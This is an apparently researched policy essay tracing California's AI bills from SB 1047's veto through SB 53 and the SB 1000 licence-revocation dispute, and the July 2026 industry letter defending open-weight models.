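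On 9 September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also supported the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They thought it feasible for leading companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to adopt reasonable safeguards. OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic had judged that the amended version would probably do more good than harm. Staff at OpenAI and Meta were divided, since Łukasz Kaiser of OpenAI and three Meta employees signed the veto letter.

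### Wiener's replies on shutdown and liability

Wiener answered on shutdown that developers had to be able to shut down only the models in their possession, so the duty ended once they open-sourced a model. He wrote this in May and repeated it to Lofgren on 11 August (Wiener, 2024). He also thought the rule was easier on open developers than on closed ones, because the open developers' duty would expire.

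Andreessen Horowitz had already disputed this. It argued that the bill's definition of a full shutdown covered derivatives only if they were under the developer's control, but set no such condition for the original model. Wiener's intention was plain, but a company deciding whether to publish weights could not be sure that a court would follow it over the text. After the August amendments, Gandhi, writing for Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, said in *Setting the Record Straight* that the duty applied only to models within the original developer's control.

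If that is right, Lofgren's prediction about entrepreneurs has little to do with open models. A start-up that runs its own copy does not depend on the developer's shutdown switch, unlike one that rents access to a closed model. But the supplier of a closed model could already cut off a start-up without SB 1047.

Wiener argued that the bill changed liability less than people thought. Anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under California law for failing to take reasonable care. SB 1047 would explain what reasonable care required, and only the Attorney General could sue under it. Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability was narrow, because contracts usually govern the use of software and courts then bar negligence claims for purely economic losses. But that rule would not protect a developer whose model had contributed to deaths, and the bill was partly about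 mass casualties. The firm was more convincing about penalties. The state could demand 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, which goes well beyond an ordinary claim for damages.

Wiener conceded more on derivative models. He said in May that he was considering changing the definition, and later promised that open source developers would not be liable for models that others had substantially fine-tuned, as Bloomberg Law reported.

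### The August amendments

The Assembly's Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill on 15 August, a week after Mozilla's letter and just over three weeks after Anthropic's. The amendments replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, dropped the Frontier Model Division, and limited the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Three of the four requests from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face concerned provisions that changed, but Anthropic had made proposals on those provisions too.

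| Request of 8 August | Amended bill | Anthropic's proposal of 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| Define "reasonable assurance" | A duty of "reasonable care" instead | Judge "reasonable care" partly by the quality of the developer's safety protocol |
| Reconsider duties for derivatives | Whoever spends more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model becomes responsible for the result | Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater |
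| Make the Frontier Model Division update the thresholds, with consultation | Division abolished; the Government Operations Agency may revise the definition of a covered model | Abolish the division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold |
| Broaden the definition of open source | No reported change | None |

Anthropic's letter explains these results better than the letter from Mozilla and its partners. Anthropic had suggested the $10 million figure and named the agency that took over the thresholds. Mozilla and its partners had wanted to give the Frontier Model Division clearer instructions rather than abolish it. Their one request that led to no reported change was for a broader definition of open source, which Anthropic had not asked for.

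Wiener publicly credited Anthropic. He told Lawfare that he was "not wedded" to the division and was open to Anthropic's proposed amendment. In a statement quoted by Pluribus News, he said that he had accepted a number of "very reasonable" amendments from Anthropic. The wording and timing support his account, though a politician may prefer to credit a respected AI company over his critics. Andreessen Horowitz also attacked the perjury clause, but ten days after Anthropic had asked the committee's chair to remove it.

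Open source developers probably had more influence before August. Wiener told Lofgren that he had already made several substantial changes in direct response to the developers' concerns, and TIME reported that he had amended the bill after their criticism. In May he had described meetings with many people in the open source community. This is good evidence that the criticism changed the bill, but Wiener didn't attribute the changes to any particular letter.

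Even with the $10 million rule, the amended bill left the original developer responsible for cheap modifications, which are the ones it is least able to foresee or prevent. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that cost $200 million to train. If another company spends $40 million on further training, it becomes responsible for the new version. If a stranger spends $200 removing the safeguards, the original developer remains responsible for that version, although it has broken the law only if it failed to take reasonable care.

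On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed, and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic was still unhappy about some powers to intervene before any harm had occurred, and about the short deadlines for reporting incidents. Lofgren and Eshoo praised the new requirements for public reporting but remained opposed. They argued that California could not stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous derivative model, which Californians could then download.

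The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 and the Senate passed it 29 to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). On 30 August, the day after the final vote, Mozilla (2024) added a note to its website asking Newsom to consider the serious harm the bill might do to open source.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

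In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the public could get "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He did not mention open source, open weights, derivatives or shutdown.

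Some of Newsom's reasoning resembles the letters. The trade groups had asked for rules on misuse rather than development, and several signers of the letter requesting a veto had told him to regulate uses. Lofgren and the university researchers had complained of weak evidence, and Newsom wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Like nearly all the opponents, he worried about innovation.

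Newsom disagreed with the letters on other points. The trade groups had called the harms theoretical, but he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. Although Lofgren and Eshoo wanted California to defer to Congress, he wrote that the state might well need to act alone. He and Andreessen Horowitz both disliked the bill's thresholds, but the firm feared that they would cover too many companies, while he feared that they would miss dangerous models.

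That last argument could be awkward for supporters of open models. Most open models were far too small for SB 1047 to cover, but a law that followed Newsom's reasoning and regulated small models with dangerous abilities might cover many more of them, including some released by universities and volunteers.

The letters may have contributed to the veto by showing how wide the opposition was, but they were only part of the pressure on Newsom. OpenAI, former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed the bill, according to Axios. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the industry's general complaint about competitiveness had an obvious appeal. Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor's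 office had not raised its criticisms while the bill could still be changed. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, blamed the influence of the "deep pocketed tech industry". Newsom's message does not show that the argument about open models, as opposed to the general outcry, made a difference.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group on the most advanced models. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had argued against SB 1047 in *Fortune*. The group published its final report in June 2025, recommending an approach it called "trust, but verify". Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

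SB 53 requires large AI companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers and revives CalCompute. The Attorney General can seek penalties from companies that break these rules, but the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, as Senator Scott Wiener's office explained in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*. It drops SB 1047's shutdown duty, compulsory audits and developer responsibility for derivatives.

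These changes removed most of what open developers had objected to. A company can publish its protocol and test results before it releases the weights, without controlling other people's copies. Reporting incidents is harder once a model is public, but the company does not have to prevent every incident or pay for the damage. The letters of 2024 may have helped discredit liability as an approach. However, Anthropic had also wanted the public to see companies' safety plans, and the working group's report is a more direct source for the new bill.

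Anthropic, which had never fully supported SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" it thought had plagued the earlier bill. Li's position is less clear, because her group's report did not endorse any particular legislation. After the legislature passed SB 53, Wiener's office quoted eight supporters, including Russell, but none had signed the veto letter.

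In its feedback on the working group's draft report, the AI Alliance recommended policies that encourage developers to publish weights. On 10 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) also wrote to the leaders of New York's legislature in the name of "the open source AI community" to oppose the RAISE Act, another bill on the safety of advanced models.

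## The 2026 letter on licences in California's AI Transparency Act

SB 53 dropped developers' responsibility for derivatives, but California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 already contained a version of it. The Act required developers of popular image, video and audio generators to build hidden origin marks into their systems' output. If a developer learned that a licensee had removed the marking function, it had to revoke the licence. In June 2026, Black Forest Labs, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla objected that this conflicted with open source licences, which are irrevocable. At the time, a new bill, SB 1000, was about to extend the Act to developers of every size. Governor Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September, with a late change that lets developers send the licensee a warning instead of revoking the licence.

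### Hidden marks and the duty to revoke

State Senator Josh Becker wrote the Act, which the legislature passed as SB 942 in the same year as SB 1047. It applied to "covered providers", meaning anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. They had to offer a free tool for checking whether a file came from their system, and give users the option of adding a visible label. They also had to include a hidden mark, called a latent disclosure, with the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Text needed no mark, but TechInformed noted that a system that generates text could still meet the Act's definition of a generative AI system.

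A mark can be metadata (descriptive information attached to the file) or a watermark hidden in the picture or sound itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000, warns that screenshots, file compression and programs like Photoshop can remove watermarks fairly easily. People can also fake them by feeding a real photograph into an AI system that returns it unchanged except for an added watermark.

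The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally required a provider that licensed its system to make the licensee agree by contract to keep the marking function. If the provider knew that a licensee had modified the system so that it could no longer mark its output, the provider had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

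*Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms, makers of cameras and other recording devices, and sites that host models. From 1 January 2027, a hosting site may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that does not place the required marks. A hosting site is any website or application from which Californians can download a system's source code or weights. This includes GitHub, Hugging Face and, as the software blog The Build pointed out in August 2026, a university's mirror site.

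### SB 1000 and the end of the user threshold

Becker presented SB 1000 as an update, saying that marking technology had changed since 2024 and that the Act did not require developers to use marks that online platforms could read. The bill required developers to follow recognised standards. It also dropped the optional visible label and let developers send users to someone else's checking tool.

Removing the million-user threshold was the change that mattered most for open models. It was already in the 26 March version described in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The Build estimated that the Act reached perhaps a dozen companies under the old definition. Without the threshold, somebody who uploaded a modified version of Stable Diffusion to a public repository would become a covered provider. The hosting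 rule would also expand to cover unmarked systems from anyone, not only the largest developers.

The Build also identified a problem with SB 1000's requirement that the marks be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Anyone who has the weights can remove the marking step in an afternoon. The Build concluded that either the words "to the extent it is technically feasible" excuse open models from the requirement, or nobody can lawfully publish them in California. The second reading is unlikely, because the rule for sites that offer weights for download covers only systems without marks. Lawmakers who meant to ban every system whose marks a user could remove would probably have written a broader rule. But a volunteer would need a lawyer to be certain of that.

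On 9 June, Becker softened the licence clause. Developers would have to act only against an "identifiable" licensee and would not have to monitor licensees. They would have 72 hours to revoke a licence, compared with 96 in the 2024 Act and 48 in an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1000 (Becker)*. In its analysis, the Assembly committee described the new wording as an effort to fit "common licensing practices", which suggests that someone had raised the subject by then. The committee had no opposition to the bill on file when it met on 16 June.

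### The coalition's objection

Tucker (2026) announced the letter in *GitHub joins coalition advocating for fixes to California AI Transparency Act* on 23 June, a month before the national industry letter on open weights. GitHub posted the text among its public policy documents. Two of the four signers, Mozilla and Hugging Face, had also written to Senator Wiener about SB 1047 in 2024. The four signers' complaint in 2026 was much narrower. They supported the Act's aims and wanted "targeted amendments" to the licence clause.

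GitHub explained that open source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, so that developers who build on someone's code, and anyone who later builds on theirs, can rely on the permission to last. It argued that a duty to revoke would be incompatible with widely used licences and could create uncertainty throughout the software supply chain.

The 2024 Act already required revocation, though GitHub described it as something the "proposed language" would require. That rule took effect on 2 August, while SB 1000 was still waiting for a vote, so defeating the bill would have left the old clause in place. The four needed an amendment, and the end of the threshold made it more urgent because the clause would now apply to small developers who publish models under standard licences and have no legal department.

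The coalition also argued that revocation was unnecessary because the law directly covered developers who modify and deploy AI systems. Under the 2024 Act, that was true only of developers with more than a million users. SB 1000 would make the claim much more accurate, because anyone who made a modified system publicly accessible would probably count as a covered provider. The argument therefore depended on the same extension of the Act that made the licence clause a problem for small developers. It also did not address private use. Someone who removed the marking function and used the system privately to produce fake news photographs would not be offering it to the public, so they would have had no marking duty as a provider.

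As an alternative, the four pointed to the code of practice on transparency under the EU's AI Act. According to GitHub, the code recognises that open source development is different and accepts a notice in the documentation informing downstream users of best practices. A notice is easy to provide and requires no change to the licence. But it doesn't stop users from removing the marks, so the proposal depended on the state's ability to find and sue those who did.

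### The Software Freedom Conservancy's reply

Bradley Kühn (2026) answered the letter on 3 July in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free and open source software. He thought the law was good on balance and accused the four of using "misdirection and disinformation" to avoid work that would benefit their users.

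Kühn first argued that the dispute was moot because no widely used generative AI system was close to being open source. Users typically install a thin program that sends requests to secret software on a company's server. He noted that GitHub had not named any system whose distribution the law would prevent, which was a fair criticism of the announcement. But whether a developer can revoke a licence depends on the licence, not on whether the training data and code are also public. Kühn was also writing about widely used systems, while SB 1000 was about to cover systems with very few users.

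Permissive licences such as MIT and BSD let people do almost anything with the software if they keep the copyright notice. Kühn agreed that these licences are irrevocable. But they also allow anyone who passes the software on to add conditions, so a company could release a model under the MIT licence plus a term that satisfied California.

The third part of Kühn's case concerned copyleft licences, which require people who distribute a modified version to do so under the same licence. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL). Under section 12 of its third version, anyone who cannot comply with both the licence and another legal obligation may not distribute the software at all. Kühn also noted that termination already exists in open source, since the GPL ends automatically for anyone who violates it.

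Section 12 resolves the conflict only by stopping distribution, which offers little reassurance to a developer who wants to publish a model. The comparison with automatic termination is also weak. The GPL ends when somebody breaks its terms, and removing a watermark does not break them, because the licence allows people to modify the software. Kühn's fallback was to add a term under section 7 if a court ever found the licence and the Act incompatible.

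The Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026) is a template letter to Becker, dated 4 July. It has blanks for the sender's years of experience and the signature "J. Hobbyist". Kühn asked supporters to put it into their own words, so the template is evidence of the Conservancy's view, not of how many people shared it. In it, the Conservancy makes the same case more briefly and politely, and finds "no fatal flaws" in the bill. It also says that the definitions, the checking tool and the marking duty do not contradict open source licences, but this does not address the coalition's objection, which was to the licence clause that comes after them.

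On 17 August WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that helps people record and preserve video evidence, told Becker that it found the analysis in the Conservancy's reply persuasive and asked him to keep the termination duty as drafted. WITNESS argued that once a licensee had removed the marks, termination was the only way left to stop it. WITNESS overlooked the duties a licensee would have as a provider if it published the modified system, but its argument was a good answer on private use, where the coalition's argument was weakest.

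### A modified image model

Suppose a small lab in Fresno publishes an image model under the plain MIT licence, with code that marks every image. The model has 50,000 monthly users. A programmer in San Diego, whose real name is on the account, deletes the marking code and publishes the altered version. At 9 am on a Monday, somebody emails the lab proof of this.

The lab has no duties under the 2024 Act because it has far fewer than a million users. A larger developer would have until 9 am on Friday to revoke the licence.

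Under the draft of 9 June, the lab would have had to end the programmer's permission by 9 am on Thursday. The coalition was right that the MIT licence gives the lab no way to do this. The lab would not have complied with the draft even before the email arrived, because the draft required the licence itself to include a right of termination.

Kühn's solution would have worked for a new release, to which the lab could have added a condition ending the user's permission if they removed the marks. But people who already had the model under the plain licence would have kept their rights, and the new version would no longer have carried the standard terms that other developers know and trust. If the lab also relied on the EU's exemption for open models, it might have had to persuade the European Commission that the condition was one of the few safety terms the exemption allows.

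The Build argued the clause would hardly affect publishers who use permissive licences, because they have no licensees "in the relevant sense". That is doubtful, since the MIT licence is still a licence and the lab knows who the programmer is. If the account had been anonymous, the lab would not have had to act or investigate.

Under the final law, the lab has until Thursday morning to either end the programmer's permission or send a notice. If the notice arrives at 9 am on Thursday, the programmer has 96 hours, until 9 am on Monday, to restore the marks or stop using and distributing the model, and to tell the lab which they did. If the lab hears nothing, or hears that the programmer has done neither, it must report the programmer to the state's Attorney General. The MIT licence stays in force throughout, but the programmer's duty comes from state law, and a copyright licence does not permit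 anyone to break other laws.

### How the clause changed

The legislature passed SB 1000 before its session ended on 31 August, the deadline given in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, no longer requires developers to write anything into the licence. They only have to tell licensees about their obligations when they provide it.

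| Version | Developers covered | Duty on learning that a licensee has broken the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act | More than a million monthly users | Revoke the licence within 96 hours |
| SB 1000, March 2026 | Any size | Revoke the licence within 48 hours |
| SB 1000, 9 June 2026 | Any size | End an identifiable licensee's permission within 72 hours; no duty to monitor |
| SB 1000 as signed | Any size | End an identifiable licensee's permission or send a notice within 72 hours; report to the Attorney General if the licensee does not comply; no duty to monitor |

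The coalition's letter probably did not cause the changes of 9 June, because GitHub did not announce the letter until two weeks later. The signers may have spoken to Becker privately before the changes, but that would be evidence of lobbying, not of the letter's effect.

The notice option is a better candidate. The duty to terminate was still in the bill on 17 August, when WITNESS asked Becker to preserve it, so lawmakers changed it in the last two weeks of the session, about eight weeks after the announcement. The change removed the compulsion that the four had objected to, against the wishes of WITNESS and the Conservancy. The four had wanted a notice in the documentation to be enough, but the final law also requires a warning after a known breach and, if that fails, a report to the state.

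Those extra steps look more like a response to TechNet, a technology trade association that supported the bill. Before the hearing on 16 June, TechNet had complained that the bill "places the burden of policing downstream compliance on model developers" and had asked for licensees to be directly responsible. The final clause gives licensees a direct duty and leaves persistent violations to the Attorney General. The idea of relying on notices might also have come from Europe, independently of the coalition. Becker had worked with EU lawmakers on matching rules (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*).

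The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) sums up the changes to the Act in one line about evolving technology and identifying AI-generated material. It does not mention licences, so it does not settle whether the letter influenced the changes. The letter probably contributed, given the timing and the close match on compulsory revocation. But TechNet's earlier complaint explains the rest of the clause well enough that the four cannot take credit for all of it.

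Lawmakers also protected developers who had not revoked a licence during the eight weeks when the old clause was in force. A lawsuit filed in that period cannot continue if the conduct would be legal under the new version.

The four won no concessions on the threshold or on hosting, and GitHub's announcement had mentioned neither. From January 2027, if someone shows Hugging Face that the San Diego programmer's model leaves its images unmarked, the site will have to remove it or risk a $5,000 penalty. This will partly achieve what WITNESS wanted from revocation, since a model is much harder to find once the main sites have taken it down. The Build expects hosting sites to respond with automatic filters, blocks on Californian users, or a rule that developers must vouch for their models before uploading them.

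## The July 2026 industry letter on open weights

Twenty-five companies and organisations urged US policymakers on 24 July 2026 to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Nvidia and Microsoft put the three-page letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on their websites. By 3 August it had 273 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The Trump administration was then considering limits on Chinese open models, but the signers did not mention China.

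### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked among the world's most capable models, according to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026). The weights may not have been public when the letter came out. On 22 July, The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reported that the model was still expected to go public by 27 July.

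Reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models appeared four days before the letter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The reported aims were to prevent a crippling cybersecurity incident and to protect America's lead, as Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, explained. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese developers of stealing from American closed models. Huxiu's *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026), a Chinese commentary, lists three measures that Bessent threatened:

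- sanctions
- additions to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply
- a rule making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models

The White House adviser Michael Kratsios then accused Moonshot by name of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers to a large number of prompts. This takes only a customer's access, so a competitor can distil a closed model without seeing its weights. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built a platform to do this on a large scale. China rejected the charge, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Researchers quoted by Shen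 (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, pointed to a lack of evidence.

The administration was divided. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had publicly championed open weights, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* noted. But in June, export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Even though these models were closed, the programmer Simon Willison thought the episode made it reasonable to worry about limits on open models (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*).

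### Access, competition and customer control

The letter begins with the open source programmers of the 1980s, who rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies tightly controlled their code. Their software now supports most of the internet, as well as systems used by the US military. The signers wanted AI to develop in the same way, so they defined American leadership as AI spreading to every sector of the US economy, rather than one American company having the best model. Much of the letter depends on this definition, because closed developers could provide leadership by themselves if it meant having the best model.

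On access, the signatories argued that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training their own or paying top prices for every task. In a hypothetical example, an insurer has a million small tasks a month, and one in twenty needs a top model. The top model costs 5 cents a task and a small open model half a cent. If the insurer sends everything to the top model, it pays $50,000. If it sends only the hard tasks there, it pays $2,500 for those and $4,750 for the rest, or $7,250 in total. Most of the saving comes from using a small model, however, and closed developers sell small models too. Open weights add to the saving only if open models cost less than small closed ones or push their prices down.

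The cost argument for open weights therefore depends on the signers' second argument, about competition. Any cloud company can host a model whose weights are public, so customers can choose the cheapest or fastest service. Only the developer and its chosen partners can offer a closed model. The signers expected competition among makers of models, chips and applications to lower costs and spread the gains from AI more widely, but they gave no figures.

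They also did not say who would supply the competition. Axios described open weights as a category that China dominated. Michele Catasta, who signed for Replit as president of the company, which makes software for building apps with AI, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which the whole industry would welcome given what companies were spending on AI. If Chinese models were banned, that pressure would have to come from American open models alone.

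The third argument was that open models give customers more control. A company that runs an open model itself can keep its data in house, adapt the model and move it to another supplier's machines. It also keeps its improvements to the model, whereas a company that rents a closed model may lose that work when it changes provider. Companies with the staff to run a model do get these benefits. A small firm that pays a hosting company to run the model still depends on a supplier, though it can replace that supplier more easily.

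### Cyberattacks and reliance on a few closed models

The signers conceded more about risk than Mozilla's 2023 statement, which treated abuse as a problem that open and proprietary technology share. They called the risks of open weights "real and distinct" and acknowledged that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and can hardly track or undo the changes other people make to it.

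The signers nevertheless thought prohibition was the wrong response. They argued that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. But a defender could rent a closed model, so this argument supports open weights only if renting is inadequate. Nvidia gave a reason why it would be three days later, when it launched an alliance for open and secure AI. According to Axios, the company said that defenders who cannot run and adapt a model on their own machines are held back just when speed matters most.

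Even if that is right, it does not help when a model is found to be too dangerous after release. The signers also limited this argument to cyberattacks and did not mention biological weapons. Several organisations had raised biological weapons with the Commerce Department in 2024, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised them again when he declined to sign.

The signers then argued that closed models have safety risks too. They said that outsiders cannot see when a closed model fails, and that intruders can breach it. If the economy relies on only a few such models, each becomes a "single point of failure". The signers did not cite the withdrawal of Fable 5, but it fits this description because every customer lost the model at once. A company with its own copy of an open model could have kept using it. However, a flaw in a popular open model can spread just as widely, because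 every copy has it.

The signers argued that open source software had shown that transparency can be safer than secrecy. Huxiu objected to the comparison because nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code. The objection is sound, but it only weakens the signers' argument, because outsiders can still test a model, and can do so more thoroughly if they have the weights. The signers also wrote about testing, including red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults.

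### The passage on distillation

The letter's support for distillation was the only part that surprised Willison. The signers described distillation as a widely used way to improve and check models, and as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. They accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise legitimate concerns, but argued that these efforts call for targeted legal and commercial measures rather than sweeping restrictions on the technique.

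The signers did not say where lawful distillation ends and unlawful extraction begins. Distilling a company's own large model into a smaller, cheaper one is plainly lawful, and breaking into a competitor's servers to copy outputs is plainly unlawful, but most of the dispute is about cases in between. For example, a developer might open thousands of ordinary paid accounts with a competitor, collect ten million answers and train on them, although the terms of service forbid it. The developer would have paid for every answer but broken a contract. The signers' wording would let one reader call this unlawful extraction and another call it a commercial disagreement. Huxiu saw the passage as an attempt to shape the rules before anyone had written them.

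### Requests and omissions

The signers asked policymakers to do five things:

1. Give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.
2. Invest in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation.
3. Avoid premature restrictions on open models that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas.
4. Consider how applications built on AI models can expand the "sovereign use of AI".
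5. Keep legitimate distillation separate from misappropriation.

LAION had asked the EU for public computing power in 2023, and Mozilla's coalition did the same in 2025. The third request, the urgent one, was about "premature" restrictions. That word implies that a later restriction might be timely, but the signers named no capability, test or event that would justify one. The Commerce Department's 2024 report was more precise because it included a plan for warning signs and thresholds.

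The signers also named no bill, agency or country. Setting their text beside the measures under discussion shows how much they left open.

| Possible measure | Position in the letter |
|---|---|
| Ban on publishing the weights of powerful models | Opposed |
| Ban on using Chinese open models | Not mentioned; the arguments about price and choice count against it |
| Sanctions on a company for unlawful distillation | Acceptable if "targeted" |
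| Compulsory disclosure of the use of Chinese models | Not mentioned |
| Compulsory safety tests before release | Not mentioned; the signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" |

The letter does not mention China, and the press interpreted it in two ways. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, read it as a warning to the government not to drive more users to Chinese systems, which would be a reason not to restrict American open models. Forlini read it as a protest against a ban on Chinese open models, as did Catasta, who said that such a ban would "create an awful precedent".

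Both readings fit the text. A company that wanted Chinese models kept out of American hospitals could have signed, and so could a company that used Kimi K3 every day. The vague wording probably helped recruit signers, but it also makes it harder to tell whether later policy gave them what they asked for, since almost anything short of a general ban on open weights could count.

### From 25 signatories to 273

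Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, promoted the letter in his first post on X. Willison wrote that Microsoft had shepherded it, and Huxiu also described Microsoft as the leader of the effort. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading sellers of closed models, did not sign at first, as The Next Web noted in *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*.

OpenAI signed almost at once. It had not signed when Lichtenberg wrote on the afternoon of 24 July, but Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), also dated 24 July, included it among 32 signatories. Google was still missing on 25 July, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Google had joined by the morning of 26 July in China, when IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026) reported 50 signatories.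 Amazon signed on 27 July, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

| Date | Signatories | Notable additions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July, at publication | 25 | |
| 24–25 July | 32 | OpenAI, GitHub, Cisco |
| 26 July | 50 | Google, AMD, Cloudflare |
| 27 July | More than 50 | Amazon |
| 2 August | 235 | |
| 3 August | 273 | |

All 25 original signatories were still on the final list. Anthropic never joined, and neither did Apple.

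The text changed by only one hyphen when the new signers joined. In the August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), "Open-weight models" became "Open weight models" in the sentence that defines them. The signers still expected rivalry across "cloud chips", presumably a slip for cloud services and chips. When Amazon signed, Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, said that the company supported the letter's broad direction but that parts of it needed further definition over time.

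### What the signatories sell or give away

Most of the 273 signatories are software companies, many of them small start-ups. The table groups some of the better-known names by their main business.

| Group | Examples | What they sell or give away |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hardware | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Groq, Dell, Lenovo | Processors and computers for training and running models |
| Cloud and hosting | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave, DigitalOcean, Hugging Face | Computing time, storage and access to other developers' models |
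| Model developers | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs | Paid access to closed models, free weights, or both |
| Users of models | Replit, Uber, Spotify, Siemens, Comcast, CrowdStrike | Products and services that can use other companies' models |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, General Catalyst, ARK Invest | Capital, in return for a share in companies or their profits |
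| Non-profits | Linux Foundation, Mozilla, EleutherAI, Open Compute Project Foundation | Free software, models or hardware designs, and support for the people who make them |

The groups overlap a good deal. Google designs chips, rents out computing power and sells access to its closed Gemini models, but it gives away its Gemma models. Webull reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said when endorsing the letter that Gemma had been downloaded more than 300 million times. Amazon's Bedrock service offers both open-weight models and Claude, which is made by Anthropic, and Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor. OpenAI sells mostly closed models. Mistral and Black Forest Labs give some models away and sell access to others.

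It matters little to a chip company who trained a model, because customers need processors to run it whether it is open or closed, American or Chinese. Replit, by contrast, buys or downloads the models behind its product. Catasta told Forlini that Replit had found Kimi K3 "pretty exceptional" at design in early tests. The security companies on the list, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell the kind of defence that the signers said needed open models.

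Some of the 273 entries are related organisations. Microsoft owns GitHub, and IBM owns Red Hat. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator signed, as did the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group whose founding the two investors led in 2025, according to Huxiu. A company's signature also does not show what its staff think. In the same week, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a petition for tools to "deliberately pace" the development of frontier AI, according to Axios. A person could consistently support both the letter and the petition, since a slower pace would not require anyone to keep weights secret.

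### Scholars in 2023, companies in 2026

LAION's first letter to the European Parliament, in April 2023, had 27 individual supporters, 20 of them professors. No individuals or universities signed the 2026 letter. Companies also campaigned in 2023, when European executives wrote to the EU and Andreessen Horowitz organised a letter to President Biden. But Nvidia, Amazon and Google did not sign LAION's letters, the July position paper or Mozilla's statement as companies. Their signatures gave the 2026 letter much of the weight that professors had given LAION's.

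Of the six organisations behind the July 2023 position paper, GitHub, Hugging Face and EleutherAI also signed the 2026 letter, while Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future did not. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which helped organise the March 2024 letter to the Commerce Department, did not sign either.

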